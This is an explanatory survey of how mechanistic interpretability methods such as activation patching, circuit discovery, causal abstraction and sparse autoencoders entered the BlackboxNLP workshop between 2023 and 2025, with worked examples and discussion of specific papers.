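# BlackboxNLP from 2023 to 2025: how mechanistic interpretability entered the workshop

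## The workshop and the methods behind the change

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Neural networks had made such software much more accurate but harder to understand. Researchers could measure how well a network performed and still have little idea what it had learned. The first workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018. Its three organisers reported 76 submissions in the proceedings (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*) and more than 600 sign-ups in a review of the day (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*).

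The workshop runs alongside a larger conference. The list of editions on the website of BlackboxNLP (2025) shows that this has been EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) every year except 2019, when the host was the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Researchers can submit work in two forms, which the call for papers of BlackboxNLP (2023) sets out. An archival paper reports finished research in up to eight pages, goes through anonymous review and appears in the proceedings. An extended abstract has two pages, may describe work in progress or work already published outside NLP, and stays out of the proceedings so that its authors can still publish it elsewhere. (The 2018 volume is an exception and prints the abstracts too.)

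Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts, became much more visible at BlackboxNLP in the editions from 2023 to 2025. Some of its methods had already been present at the workshop for years, so the change was not a complete break with earlier work.

### Probing and the objection to it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Early BlackboxNLP research was mostly about what linguistic knowledge the networks had learned, and probing was a common method. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural, from the activations alone. If the classifier does well, the activations contain the information.

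Other researchers tested only the network's behaviour, using sentences built around a single point of grammar. Jumelet and Hupkes checked whether a model distinguished the correct use of "any" in "I did not eat any cookies" from its incorrect use in the same sentence without the negation. It did, though less reliably as the distance between "not" and "any" grew. Another group tried to extract syntactic trees from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token.

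Alishahi and colleagues were already wary of probing in their review. They cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which classifiers recovered parts of speech quite accurately from an untrained network with random weights. The activations of such a network still encode the identity of nearby words, and a classifier can learn for itself how those words map to parts of speech.

Better controls help with that problem, but they do not answer the standard objection that finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. A network may compute whether a subject is singular or plural but not use that information to choose the verb. Testing this requires changing the activation and observing the output. The best paper of 2018 was an early example. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes for subject number and then used the probes' errors to adjust the network's activations,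 which improved its predictions. The organisers also wanted agreed ways of evaluating such analyses. They hoped for shared tasks, in which teams submit methods to be scored on the same data, and the 2025 workshop ran one.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the most direct way to make such a change. It replaces an internal activation with the value that the same activation takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe in six steps, which works like this for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary":

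1. Write a second sentence that differs in the respect of interest. If the second half reads "Mary gave an apple to", the right answer becomes "John", and only one word has changed.
2. Choose an activation to test, for instance the output of one attention head at the last word. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token's position to another's, and a model has many of them in each layer.
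3. Run the model on the second sentence and save that activation.
4. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite the chosen activation with the saved one. Everything later in the network now works from the patched value.
5. Look at the output. The usual measure is the logit difference, meaning the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If the activation carried information about who receives the apple, the difference shrinks or changes sign.
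6. Repeat for every other activation that might matter.

An older technique, ablation, sets activations to zero. That breaks anything that depends on them, including the information that the text is English or that a name should come next. Patching is more selective because the two sentences have all of that in common, but it only traces the difference between them. The components that lead the model to expect a name rather than a verb do the same job in both runs, so this pair of sentences cannot reveal them. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats, would reveal more of the relevant components but less about what each one does.

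The direction of the patch also matters. The recipe above puts an activation from the altered sentence into a run on the original, which tests whether the original activation is necessary for the right answer. Putting an activation from the original into a run on the altered sentence tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Mary" back. Suppose two heads can each supply the name without the other. Restoring either one brings the name back, but spoiling only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both. If the two heads have to work together, spoiling either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real models contain both arrangements, so a patch without effect is weak evidence that a component does not matter.

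### Circuits

Patching one component at a time gives a list of the components that matter. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Later work keeps returning to an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In that paper, Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the Mary and John task (with a drink instead of the apple in the sentence above) and looked for the circuit that performs it in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads.

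They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads with a direct effect on the answer, then for heads that influence those, and so on. To do this, they used a variant of patching that alters only the route between two chosen components. They found 26 heads, whose main groups follow a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this on and steer attention away from "John". The last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

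To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. The full model favoured the right name by an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that. This is a measure of faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces what the full model does under intervention.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still lack part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. A smaller circuit without these backup heads came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head circuit did. So the researchers added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave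 alike. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed heads at random or in whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between them, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit is a real finding about GPT-2 small, but it is incomplete by this test.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

In the Mary and John case, the researchers relied partly on interpretation to get from a set of heads to a procedure. They looked at what each group of heads attended to and copied, and assigned that group a role. Causal abstraction tests the procedure itself. The claim is that a simple causal model faithfully summarises a network, and researchers check it by making matching interventions on both.

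In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with the sum 12 + 9. On paper, one adds the units (2 + 9 = 11), writes down 1 and carries 1, then adds the carry to the tens to get 21. A causal model of this procedure has a variable for the carry, and the hypothesis is that an activation in the network plays the same part.

A second sum, 11 + 3, has a carry of 0 because its units add up to 4. If the causal model runs on 12 + 9 with the carry fixed to its value from 11 + 3, the units digit is still 1, but the tens digit drops from 2 to 1, so the model gives 11 instead of 21. Running a model on one input while fixing a variable or activation to its value from another input is called an interchange intervention. The researcher then does the same to the network, where the method is known as activation patching. She saves the activation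 that supposedly holds the carry while the network processes 11 + 3, and patches it into the run on 12 + 9. The network passes if it also answers 11.

The test provides some evidence because only a wrong sum, 11, fits the hypothesis. If the network still answered 21, there would be no sign that it uses this activation for the carry. An answer of 14 would suggest that the patch had brought over the whole result of 11 + 3, so that the activation holds much more than a carry. One pair of sums proves little, so the usual score is the proportion of pairs on which the network's answer matches the causal model's prediction. These include pairs where the answer should stay the same. For example, patching in the carry from 15 + 8, which is 1, should leave the answer to 12 + 9 at 21.

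### An early case at BlackboxNLP itself

One of the first papers to do this, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), appeared at the third BlackboxNLP workshop. It studied how a network handles "not". If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. With "not", the inference reverses, so children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. A short algorithm gets every such case right by looking up which of the two words is more general, storing the result in a variable, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

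Geiger and his co-authors tested whether BERT, a widely used language model of the time, worked like this after some training on such examples. They picked 36 places in the network where BERT might store the variable, and started with probes. The probes recovered the relation between the two words at 34 of the 36 places, and they passed a control with random labels. This result clearly illustrates the objection to probing. The information was present nearly everywhere they looked, so its presence gave almost no hint of where, or whether, BERT used it.

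After trial runs at all 36 places, Geiger and colleagues chose the most promising one and swapped its activation between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. Within four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, BERT changed its answer exactly when the algorithm predicted it would. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. The match is also partial, as stated in the paper's title. The largest group covers less than 4% of the data, and the researchers searched only one place in full, with a method that could easily miss larger groups. They described the approach as promising but not yet formally grounded.

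*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits this paper and work by Vig and colleagues from the same year with the first use of activation patching on neural networks. So part of what looked new at the workshop after 2023 had come from the workshop itself.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" outside the workshop in 2020, for work on vision models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output.

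### Counting the change

The three editions from 2023 to 2025 allow a simple comparison. For each, the count takes in every archival paper whose title or abstract mentions at least one of the following:

- mechanisms, or mechanistic analysis, of a model
- circuits
- causal abstraction
- activation patching or attribution patching (a faster, gradient-based estimate of the same effect)
- sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many)

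This is a rough measure because it tracks only vocabulary. A paper can use one of these terms in passing, or do this kind of work under another name. The 2020 paper on negation, for example, would not count, because its abstract uses "interventions" and "causal dynamics", and neither is on the list. As a starting point for 2018, none of the 33 archival papers that Linzen and colleagues list has any of these terms in its title.

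## The 2023 edition in Singapore: a panel on mechanistic interpretability and a mixed programme

The sixth BlackboxNLP took place in Singapore on 7 December 2023. In BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023), the organisers report 66 submissions, from which they accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts. The workshop also featured 19 papers from the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the main conference's proceedings. (The printed programme has slightly more of both, with 18 abstracts and 24 Findings papers.)

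Both invited speakers planned to discuss causes inside language models, according to their abstracts on the BlackboxNLP website. Half of Zhijing Jin's talk on causal analysis treated robustness as a comparison between the causes of a human's decision and those of a model's, and the other half covered interventions on the model's internals. Antoine Bosselut's talk, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning", criticized the best methods for interpreting a model's knowledge for giving few practical hints on how to change it. Bosselut presented a way to find small subnetworks that hold particular pieces of knowledge, and an algorithm that writes new facts into a model's weights while the model is in use and then reasons with them.

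The day closed with an hour-long panel called "Mechanistic Interpretability". The proceedings do not name the panellists or record the discussion.

Eight of the full papers were presented as talks instead of posters. In four of them, the researchers changed something inside a model and observed the effect on its output.

### The board inside an Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves to predict a legal next move, without giving it the rules or the board. Probes could still recover the board position from the model's activations, but only if the probes were small neural networks. Linear probes,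 which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, did poorly, so the model appeared to store the board in a complicated form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. The earlier probes classified each square as black, white or empty, while the new ones classified it as "mine", "yours" or empty from the current player's point of view. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with at most 75% with the old ones. This was also slightly better than the best non-linear probe on the old labels (98.7%).

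Simple arithmetic explains the jump. Suppose the model stores a number *s* for a square, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another number *t*, which is +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when *s* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of *s* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour, even though *s* and *t* together determine it. To tell "mine" from "yours", it needs only *s*. Storing "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, since the rules are the same for both colours. Nanda and colleagues take the earlier result as a warning about projecting human categories onto a model.

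A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, so they also edited the model's representation of the board. For each square, each probe supplies a "mine" direction, a list of numbers that raises the "mine" score when added to the activations. They added this direction to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a line are "mine", "yours" and empty. Playing on the empty square is legal because it traps the disc in the middle. After the edit changes that disc to "mine", the move traps nothing in that line, so the model should stop predicting it unless it traps discs in another direction.

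They tried this on 1,000 positions. For each, they took as many of the model's top predictions as the edited board had legal moves, and counted the moves that were wrong or missing. The model averaged 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 with one. Li and colleagues' more laborious method, which adjusts the activations over several rounds, averaged 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction averaged 0.02. The edits had to cover enough of the model's layers. Nanda and colleagues suspect that otherwise information from unedited layers remains, or later layers undo the edit.

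This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal representation of the board, but that representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board representation still worked at that stage (0.11 errors instead of 1.99), so the model was still using it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may also have a simpler circuit for endgames, when most empty squares are legal moves.

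Later work supports the main result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes another study that found a linear representation of the board in Othello models, though only the deeper models used it to choose moves. Evidence presented at the 2024 workshop counts against the broader claim that networks represent everything linearly.

### Machine-written explanations of neurons

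Researchers can check a probe for an Othello board against the real board, but they have no such reference for ordinary language, and a large model has far too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on a few text excerpts.

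Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked these explanations in two ways, first by observation. They read each explanation as the claim that the neuron is active on all the words described and on no others. They sampled 300 explanations from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own score. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fit the explanation and sentences on which the neuron was active. The neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its explanation, and 50% of the words on which it was active fit the explanation. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

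These were supposed to be the best explanations. They could score so well because scoring used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

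The second check intervened on the neurons. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran this test, called an interchange intervention, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, swapped the values of the top few per cent, then of more, and compared the results with those from two other rankings.

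Swapping neurons picked by their explanations worked about as well as swapping neurons picked at random. The exception was neurons with number explanations, which did better than random but still far worse than neurons picked by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words. So the swaps could work, but the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons to swap. Even when neurons were ranked by activity, the swaps needed hundreds of them. In the first layer, the top 20% of that ranking accounted for 80% of the effect, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

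The second failure might therefore be due to the neurons as much as to GPT-4's descriptions of them. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one of them would do little to help control the model. The researchers acknowledge that some explanations might have done better on other tasks, but argue that each failure should still lower one's confidence in them. They also doubt that English is precise enough to describe what neurons do. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza.

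Later researchers largely agreed that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the field turned to sparse autoencoders because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They add that the new features need the same demanding causal tests, so this part of Huang and colleagues' argument still applies.

### Locating gender bias in GPT-2 small

Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to continue with "she", and after "The doctor said that" with "he". Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, wanted to know which attention heads in GPT-2 small produce this difference, and whether retraining only those heads would reduce it. They paired each of 5,083 such sentences with one that pushes the model the other way, such as "The man said that" for the nurse, and compared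 three methods of finding the heads:

- Causal mediation analysis patches one head at a time and ranks the heads by how much the pronoun changes. It is simple, but it treats the heads as independent.
- Automated circuit discovery goes through the connections between components and removes each one that makes no difference to the task. It returns a whole circuit, at a much higher computing cost.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learns a weight for every head at once. Training favours sets of heads that change the pronoun as much as possible while staying small and disturbing the rest of the output little.

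All three methods mostly chose heads in the last layers, and five heads appeared in the top ten of all three. DiffMask+ differed most, with four heads that neither of the others chose. The agreement is encouraging, but all three methods used the same sentences and the same basic swap, so they could all be wrong in the same way. An earlier study by Vig and colleagues had located gender bias in GPT-2's middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's different test sentences, which would mean that where the bias is found depends on the data.

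They then fine-tuned different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over five runs, so negative numbers mean the model got worse. Perplexity, the measure of general language modelling, reflects how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The other columns are tests of bias.

| Part fine-tuned | Language modelling | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
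|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Heads from mediation analysis | −16.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Heads from circuit discovery | −16.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | −17.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

CrowS-Pairs, which covers gender stereotypes broadly, provides the strongest evidence for locating the heads first. Only the selected heads improved results there, and only slightly. The DiffMask+ version preferred the stereotypical sentence 55% of the time instead of 58%. On WinoBias, where sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun, the ranking was roughly reversed, and the selected heads did worse than random ones. The Professions column is a weaker test because it uses the sentences from the search itself.

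Chintam and colleagues also correctly stress that fine-tuning a small part of the model does less harm than retraining all of it. But fine-tuning ten random heads did about as much harm as fine-tuning the selected ones, and fine-tuning the last four attention layers did less, so finding the right heads did not protect the model's general ability. The paper's more lasting contribution is probably its side-by-side comparison of methods, although there was no known right answer to compare them against. The 2025 shared task later addressed this problem.

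### The other papers and the count

Judging by titles and abstracts, three of the 29 full papers in the BlackboxNLP (2023) proceedings meet the counting rule. The paper by Chintam and colleagues qualifies because it involves circuit discovery, and Tan's because it involves causal abstraction. The third, by Bhattacharya and Bojar, is borderline. It compares how neurons respond to two languages, and its abstract mentions a "mechanism" of the model only once. For 2018, only titles are available. By title alone, only Tan's paper would count in 2023, compared with none in 2018.

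The rule misses the Othello paper and the paper on neuron explanations because their abstracts contain none of the listed terms. With them, the total would be five. Two extended abstracts that were not counted also use the vocabulary in their titles, one on "backtracking circuits" and one on a tool for "mechanistically interpreting" attention heads.

Tan applied causal abstraction to the chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. When models wrote correct steps for arithmetic problems, their answers depended fairly heavily on those steps, though other internal processes seemed to play a part in some models. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) later found that models can pick the right operation and then compute the answer without writing any steps, and that written steps mainly help with the calculation.

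Most of the other papers continued the workshop's older interests. DeCarlo and colleagues studied how the contexts that allow words like "any" and "ever" differ from word to word. Sieker and Zarrieß found that BERT models struggled to predict determiners, even in fairly simple contexts. Arnold and colleagues probed a BERT model trained on text that had been scrambled to protect privacy, and found that it kept information about individual words but lost much of the information about how longer stretches of text relate to each other. Baeumel and colleagues looked for words in BERT's individual neurons and, much like Huang and colleagues, concluded that the neurons do not correspond to clear-cut units of language. Other papers presented new tools for visualisation and for explaining recommendations.

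Kletz, Amsili and Candito tested how well four language models handle negation, which a circuit study would not do. They built pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a verb is negated. In an example like theirs, "dance" would be wrong at the end of "Tom hates dancing, so he wants to" but fine at the end of "Tom hates dancing, so he doesn't want to". Only the large version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, followed the expected pattern, and negation had little effect on the smaller BERT. All four models often gave the wrong word as their first choice.

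A circuit study usually explains how one model does a task that it already does well. Huang and colleagues, for instance, wanted tasks that their model solved perfectly. There would be little to explain about negation in the smaller BERT, and it takes a behavioural test to find that out. Kletz and colleagues also found flaws in the earlier test on which they based theirs, and any search for a circuit that used the earlier test's sentences would have had the same flaws.

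## The 2024 edition in Miami: circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders and the meaning of "mechanistic"

The seventh BlackboxNLP took place in Miami on 15 November 2024. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2024) contain 35 archival papers, six more than in Singapore. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's notice *Best Paper Award at the BlackboxNLP 2024 Workshop* (2024), Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues won the best paper award. Their study, which examined only the models' outputs, tested language models on whether an actor is more likely to win an award than a battle. The probabilities that a model assigned to sentences describing the two events were a more reliable guide to its knowledge than its answer to a direct question.

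Ten of the 35 papers (29%) meet the counting rule, compared with three of 29 (10%) in 2023. Four would count if judged by title alone, compared with one in 2023 and none in 2018.

As before, the rule lets in some papers that barely belong. Ji and colleagues predicted from a model's internal states whether it was about to hallucinate, and Tighidet and colleagues predicted whether it was using knowledge from training or information in the prompt. Both abstracts mention "mechanisms", but the method in both is mainly probing. The rule also leaves some papers out. It ignores the phrase "attention mechanism", the usual name of a component, and so misses a paper by Ben Artzy and Schwartz. They replaced the internal state for "Italy" with the one for "France" while a model processed "What is the capital of Italy?". The swap changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when made in earlier layers, but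 had no effect in the last third of the layers. Including this paper and one by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks would bring the total to 12 of 35, compared with five of 29 for 2023 on the same generous reading.

Part of the growth comes from delayed publication. Four of the ten papers had been public since 2023: Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Copy Suppression*, a paper on sentiment by Tigges and colleagues, and one by Janiak and colleagues on a common way of reading the output of a model's components. Syed and colleagues had also presented theirs as a poster at another workshop that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention one possible reason for the delay, a preprint policy at the Association for Computational Linguistics, since changed, that discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting.

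### Estimating a patch instead of running it

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every activation it tests. That is slow for attention heads and much slower for the connections between components, of which there are far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed and colleagues applied it to connections, which they call edges. An edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to another component's input. The procedure has four steps:

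1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered sentence and save those activations too.
3. Go backwards through the first run, from the output to the input. This backward pass gives the gradient for each activation, meaning how fast the output measure changes when that activation changes slightly.
4. For each edge, multiply the difference between the two saved activations by the gradient, number by number, and add up the results.

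Real activations are long lists of numbers, but this example uses only two. Suppose the altered sentence changes an edge's activation by (−0.5, 1.0), and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimated effect is (−0.5 × 0.4) + (1.0 × −0.2) = −0.4. If the model favoured "Mary" over "John" by a logit difference of 3.0, patching this edge should reduce that to about 2.6. Syed and colleagues average these estimates over many pairs of sentences, ignore the sign, and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges, because a component's input is the sum of the edges leading into it, so those edges share a gradient.

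They compared attribution patching with the automated circuit discovery that Chintam and colleagues had used on gender bias, which patches edges one at a time. They tested both methods on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out: the Mary and John task, completing the documentation of Python functions, and choosing a later year in phrases like "from 1732 to 17". Attribution patching recovered the known circuits best on two tasks. On the third, the older method did better when it used a different output measure.

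Three tasks are weak evidence for the claim in the title, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits are an imperfect standard for scoring. The Mary and John circuit failed its own completeness test, so a method could score lower for finding a part that the original researchers had missed. The gain in speed is much more certain, because attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of sentences, however many edges the model has.

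The estimates were often poor. When Syed and colleagues compared them with the true effects of patching on the documentation task, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation and were on average about double the true size. The method assumes that the output measure changes in a straight line as an activation moves from its original value to its altered one. If the measure rises steeply and then levels off, the gradient at the start predicts a much larger effect than the full change produces. The worst errors involved edges from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words before the first layer. Syed and colleagues suspect that a mixture of two words' embeddings is unlike any input the model normally receives.

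Such rough estimates can still find a circuit because they only have to rank the edges, and the important ones can score well above the rest even if every score is wrong. On the Mary and John task, only six edges outside the known circuit had an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and the slower method to check the remainder. On the documentation task, this combination worked better than attribution patching alone.

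The choice of output measure also matters. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. The logit difference avoids this problem. More recently, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposed reducing the approximation errors with a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature.

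### What one attention head does

Circuit studies explain a single task, but a component may do something quite different on other text. McDougall and colleagues instead tried to explain one attention head in GPT-2 small across everything the model was trained on. The head, in layer 10 counting from zero, had puzzled earlier researchers because it lowers the score of the right name in the Mary and John task.

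The explanation is copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", components in the earlier layers predict "love" again, because models tend to repeat words from the context. The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the Mary and John task, the word to be copied is the right answer, so the same behaviour makes the right answer less likely.

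They first checked this against the head's weights. For 85% of the words and word pieces in the vocabulary, when the head attends to one, that word is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96%, the head attends most strongly to the word the model is currently predicting. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, so that it could only lower the scores of words it attended to, and only when the model was already predicting them fairly strongly. This restriction shifted the model's predictions 76.9% less, on average, than removing the head's direct effect on the output entirely. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of that effect.

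That is a high figure for ordinary web text, and it is much stronger evidence than most circuits have. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's influence is direct. They do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and the head is only one of 144 in a small model.

The result also helps explain why the Mary and John circuit still works when its name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues had credited backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppressing heads also contribute, because they stop lowering the score for "Mary" when no name mover is raising it. Two such heads account for 39% of the compensation.

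Janiak and colleagues also warn that direct logit attribution can mislead. The method treats a component's output as if it went straight to the final prediction, but in a four-layer model, later heads often remove what earlier heads added.

### Sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope

Huang and colleagues had concluded in Singapore that single neurons are a poor guide to what a model represents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a common explanation, called superposition. The model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and one neuron contributes to many of them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these directions without needing labels for the features.

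In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the computation in two stages. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, one for each feature:

*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The *W*s and *b*s are learned in training. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction. The function σ makes the list sparse by setting each number below its feature's threshold to zero. Suppose three features have values of 2.0, 0.3 and 1.1, and all three thresholds are 0.5. The list becomes 2.0, 0 and 1.1, and the decoder adds together 2.0 times the first direction, 1.1 times the third and a constant. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty for each active feature. A heavier penalty gives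 fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Training these networks for a whole model takes a lot of computing power, and earlier work on the more modern models had usually covered a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. They covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion version. The training took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They released everything under an open licence so that other researchers could use the features without repeating the training. At the same workshop, Ghilardi and colleagues presented a faster way to train an autoencoder for one layer, which was to start from the finished autoencoder of a neighbouring layer. This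 often gave better results as well.

A good reconstruction does not show that the features are meaningful. Lieberum and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text, but noted that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of quality. The benchmark behind the 2025 shared task later tested whether such features isolate known concepts.

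Google DeepMind (2025) credits Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, secret knowledge in models, and training safer models. The same post, of 19 December 2025, introduced a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models, with autoencoders for every layer of each model size, including the largest. It also includes transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input. The original remains available from Google for work on Gemma 2. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, however, the Google DeepMind team writes that it has "deprioritized" fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, though it evidently still thinks them worth supplying to others.

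### Whether concepts are directions

A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add directions together, so the autoencoder will work well only if the model stores its concepts as directions. Two papers in the BlackboxNLP volume, both co-written by Atticus Geiger, are relevant to this assumption.

Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction captures most of a text's sentiment in a range of language models, with positive at one end and negative at the other. They tested this by removing the direction from a model's activations while it classified sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, so the direction carried most, though apparently not all, of what the model used. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, which is nearly half of the full drop. Commas have no sentiment of their own, and they conclude that the model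 gathers the sentiment of the preceding words there.

Csordás and colleagues looked for a counterexample to the stronger claim that networks store everything as directions. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks distinguished positions by the magnitude at which they stored each token. Roughly, such a network might store the first token at full strength, the second at a tenth of that and the third at a hundredth, adding them together in the same memory. The second token then has no separate direction of its own. To show that the networks used this code, Csordás and colleagues learned the scale for each position and used it to change individual tokens.

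These findings are compatible, because sentiment can have a direction even if some other information does not. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that all information has a direction, but it is less clear how much the counterexample matters for large language models. The larger recurrent networks in the same study did use directions, which suggests that the smallest ones used a different code because they were short of memory. Still, a method that looks only for directions could not find such a code.

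### What "mechanistic" means

By 2024 the workshop's authors were using the word "mechanistic" for rather different kinds of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its internal representations. The copy suppression paper fits. A probe does not, because it only finds a correlation, and neither does a purely behavioural test.
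- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals. Probes now count.
- Narrow cultural: any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever their methods.
- Broad cultural: any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Geiger, Mueller and others want an even narrower technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. That would exclude much well-known work, including research on induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier. This research explains one stage of the process but not how the model recognises the pattern. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined the field by comparing it to reverse engineering a compiled program. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the mechanistic community, wrote in a 2022 guide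 that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste.

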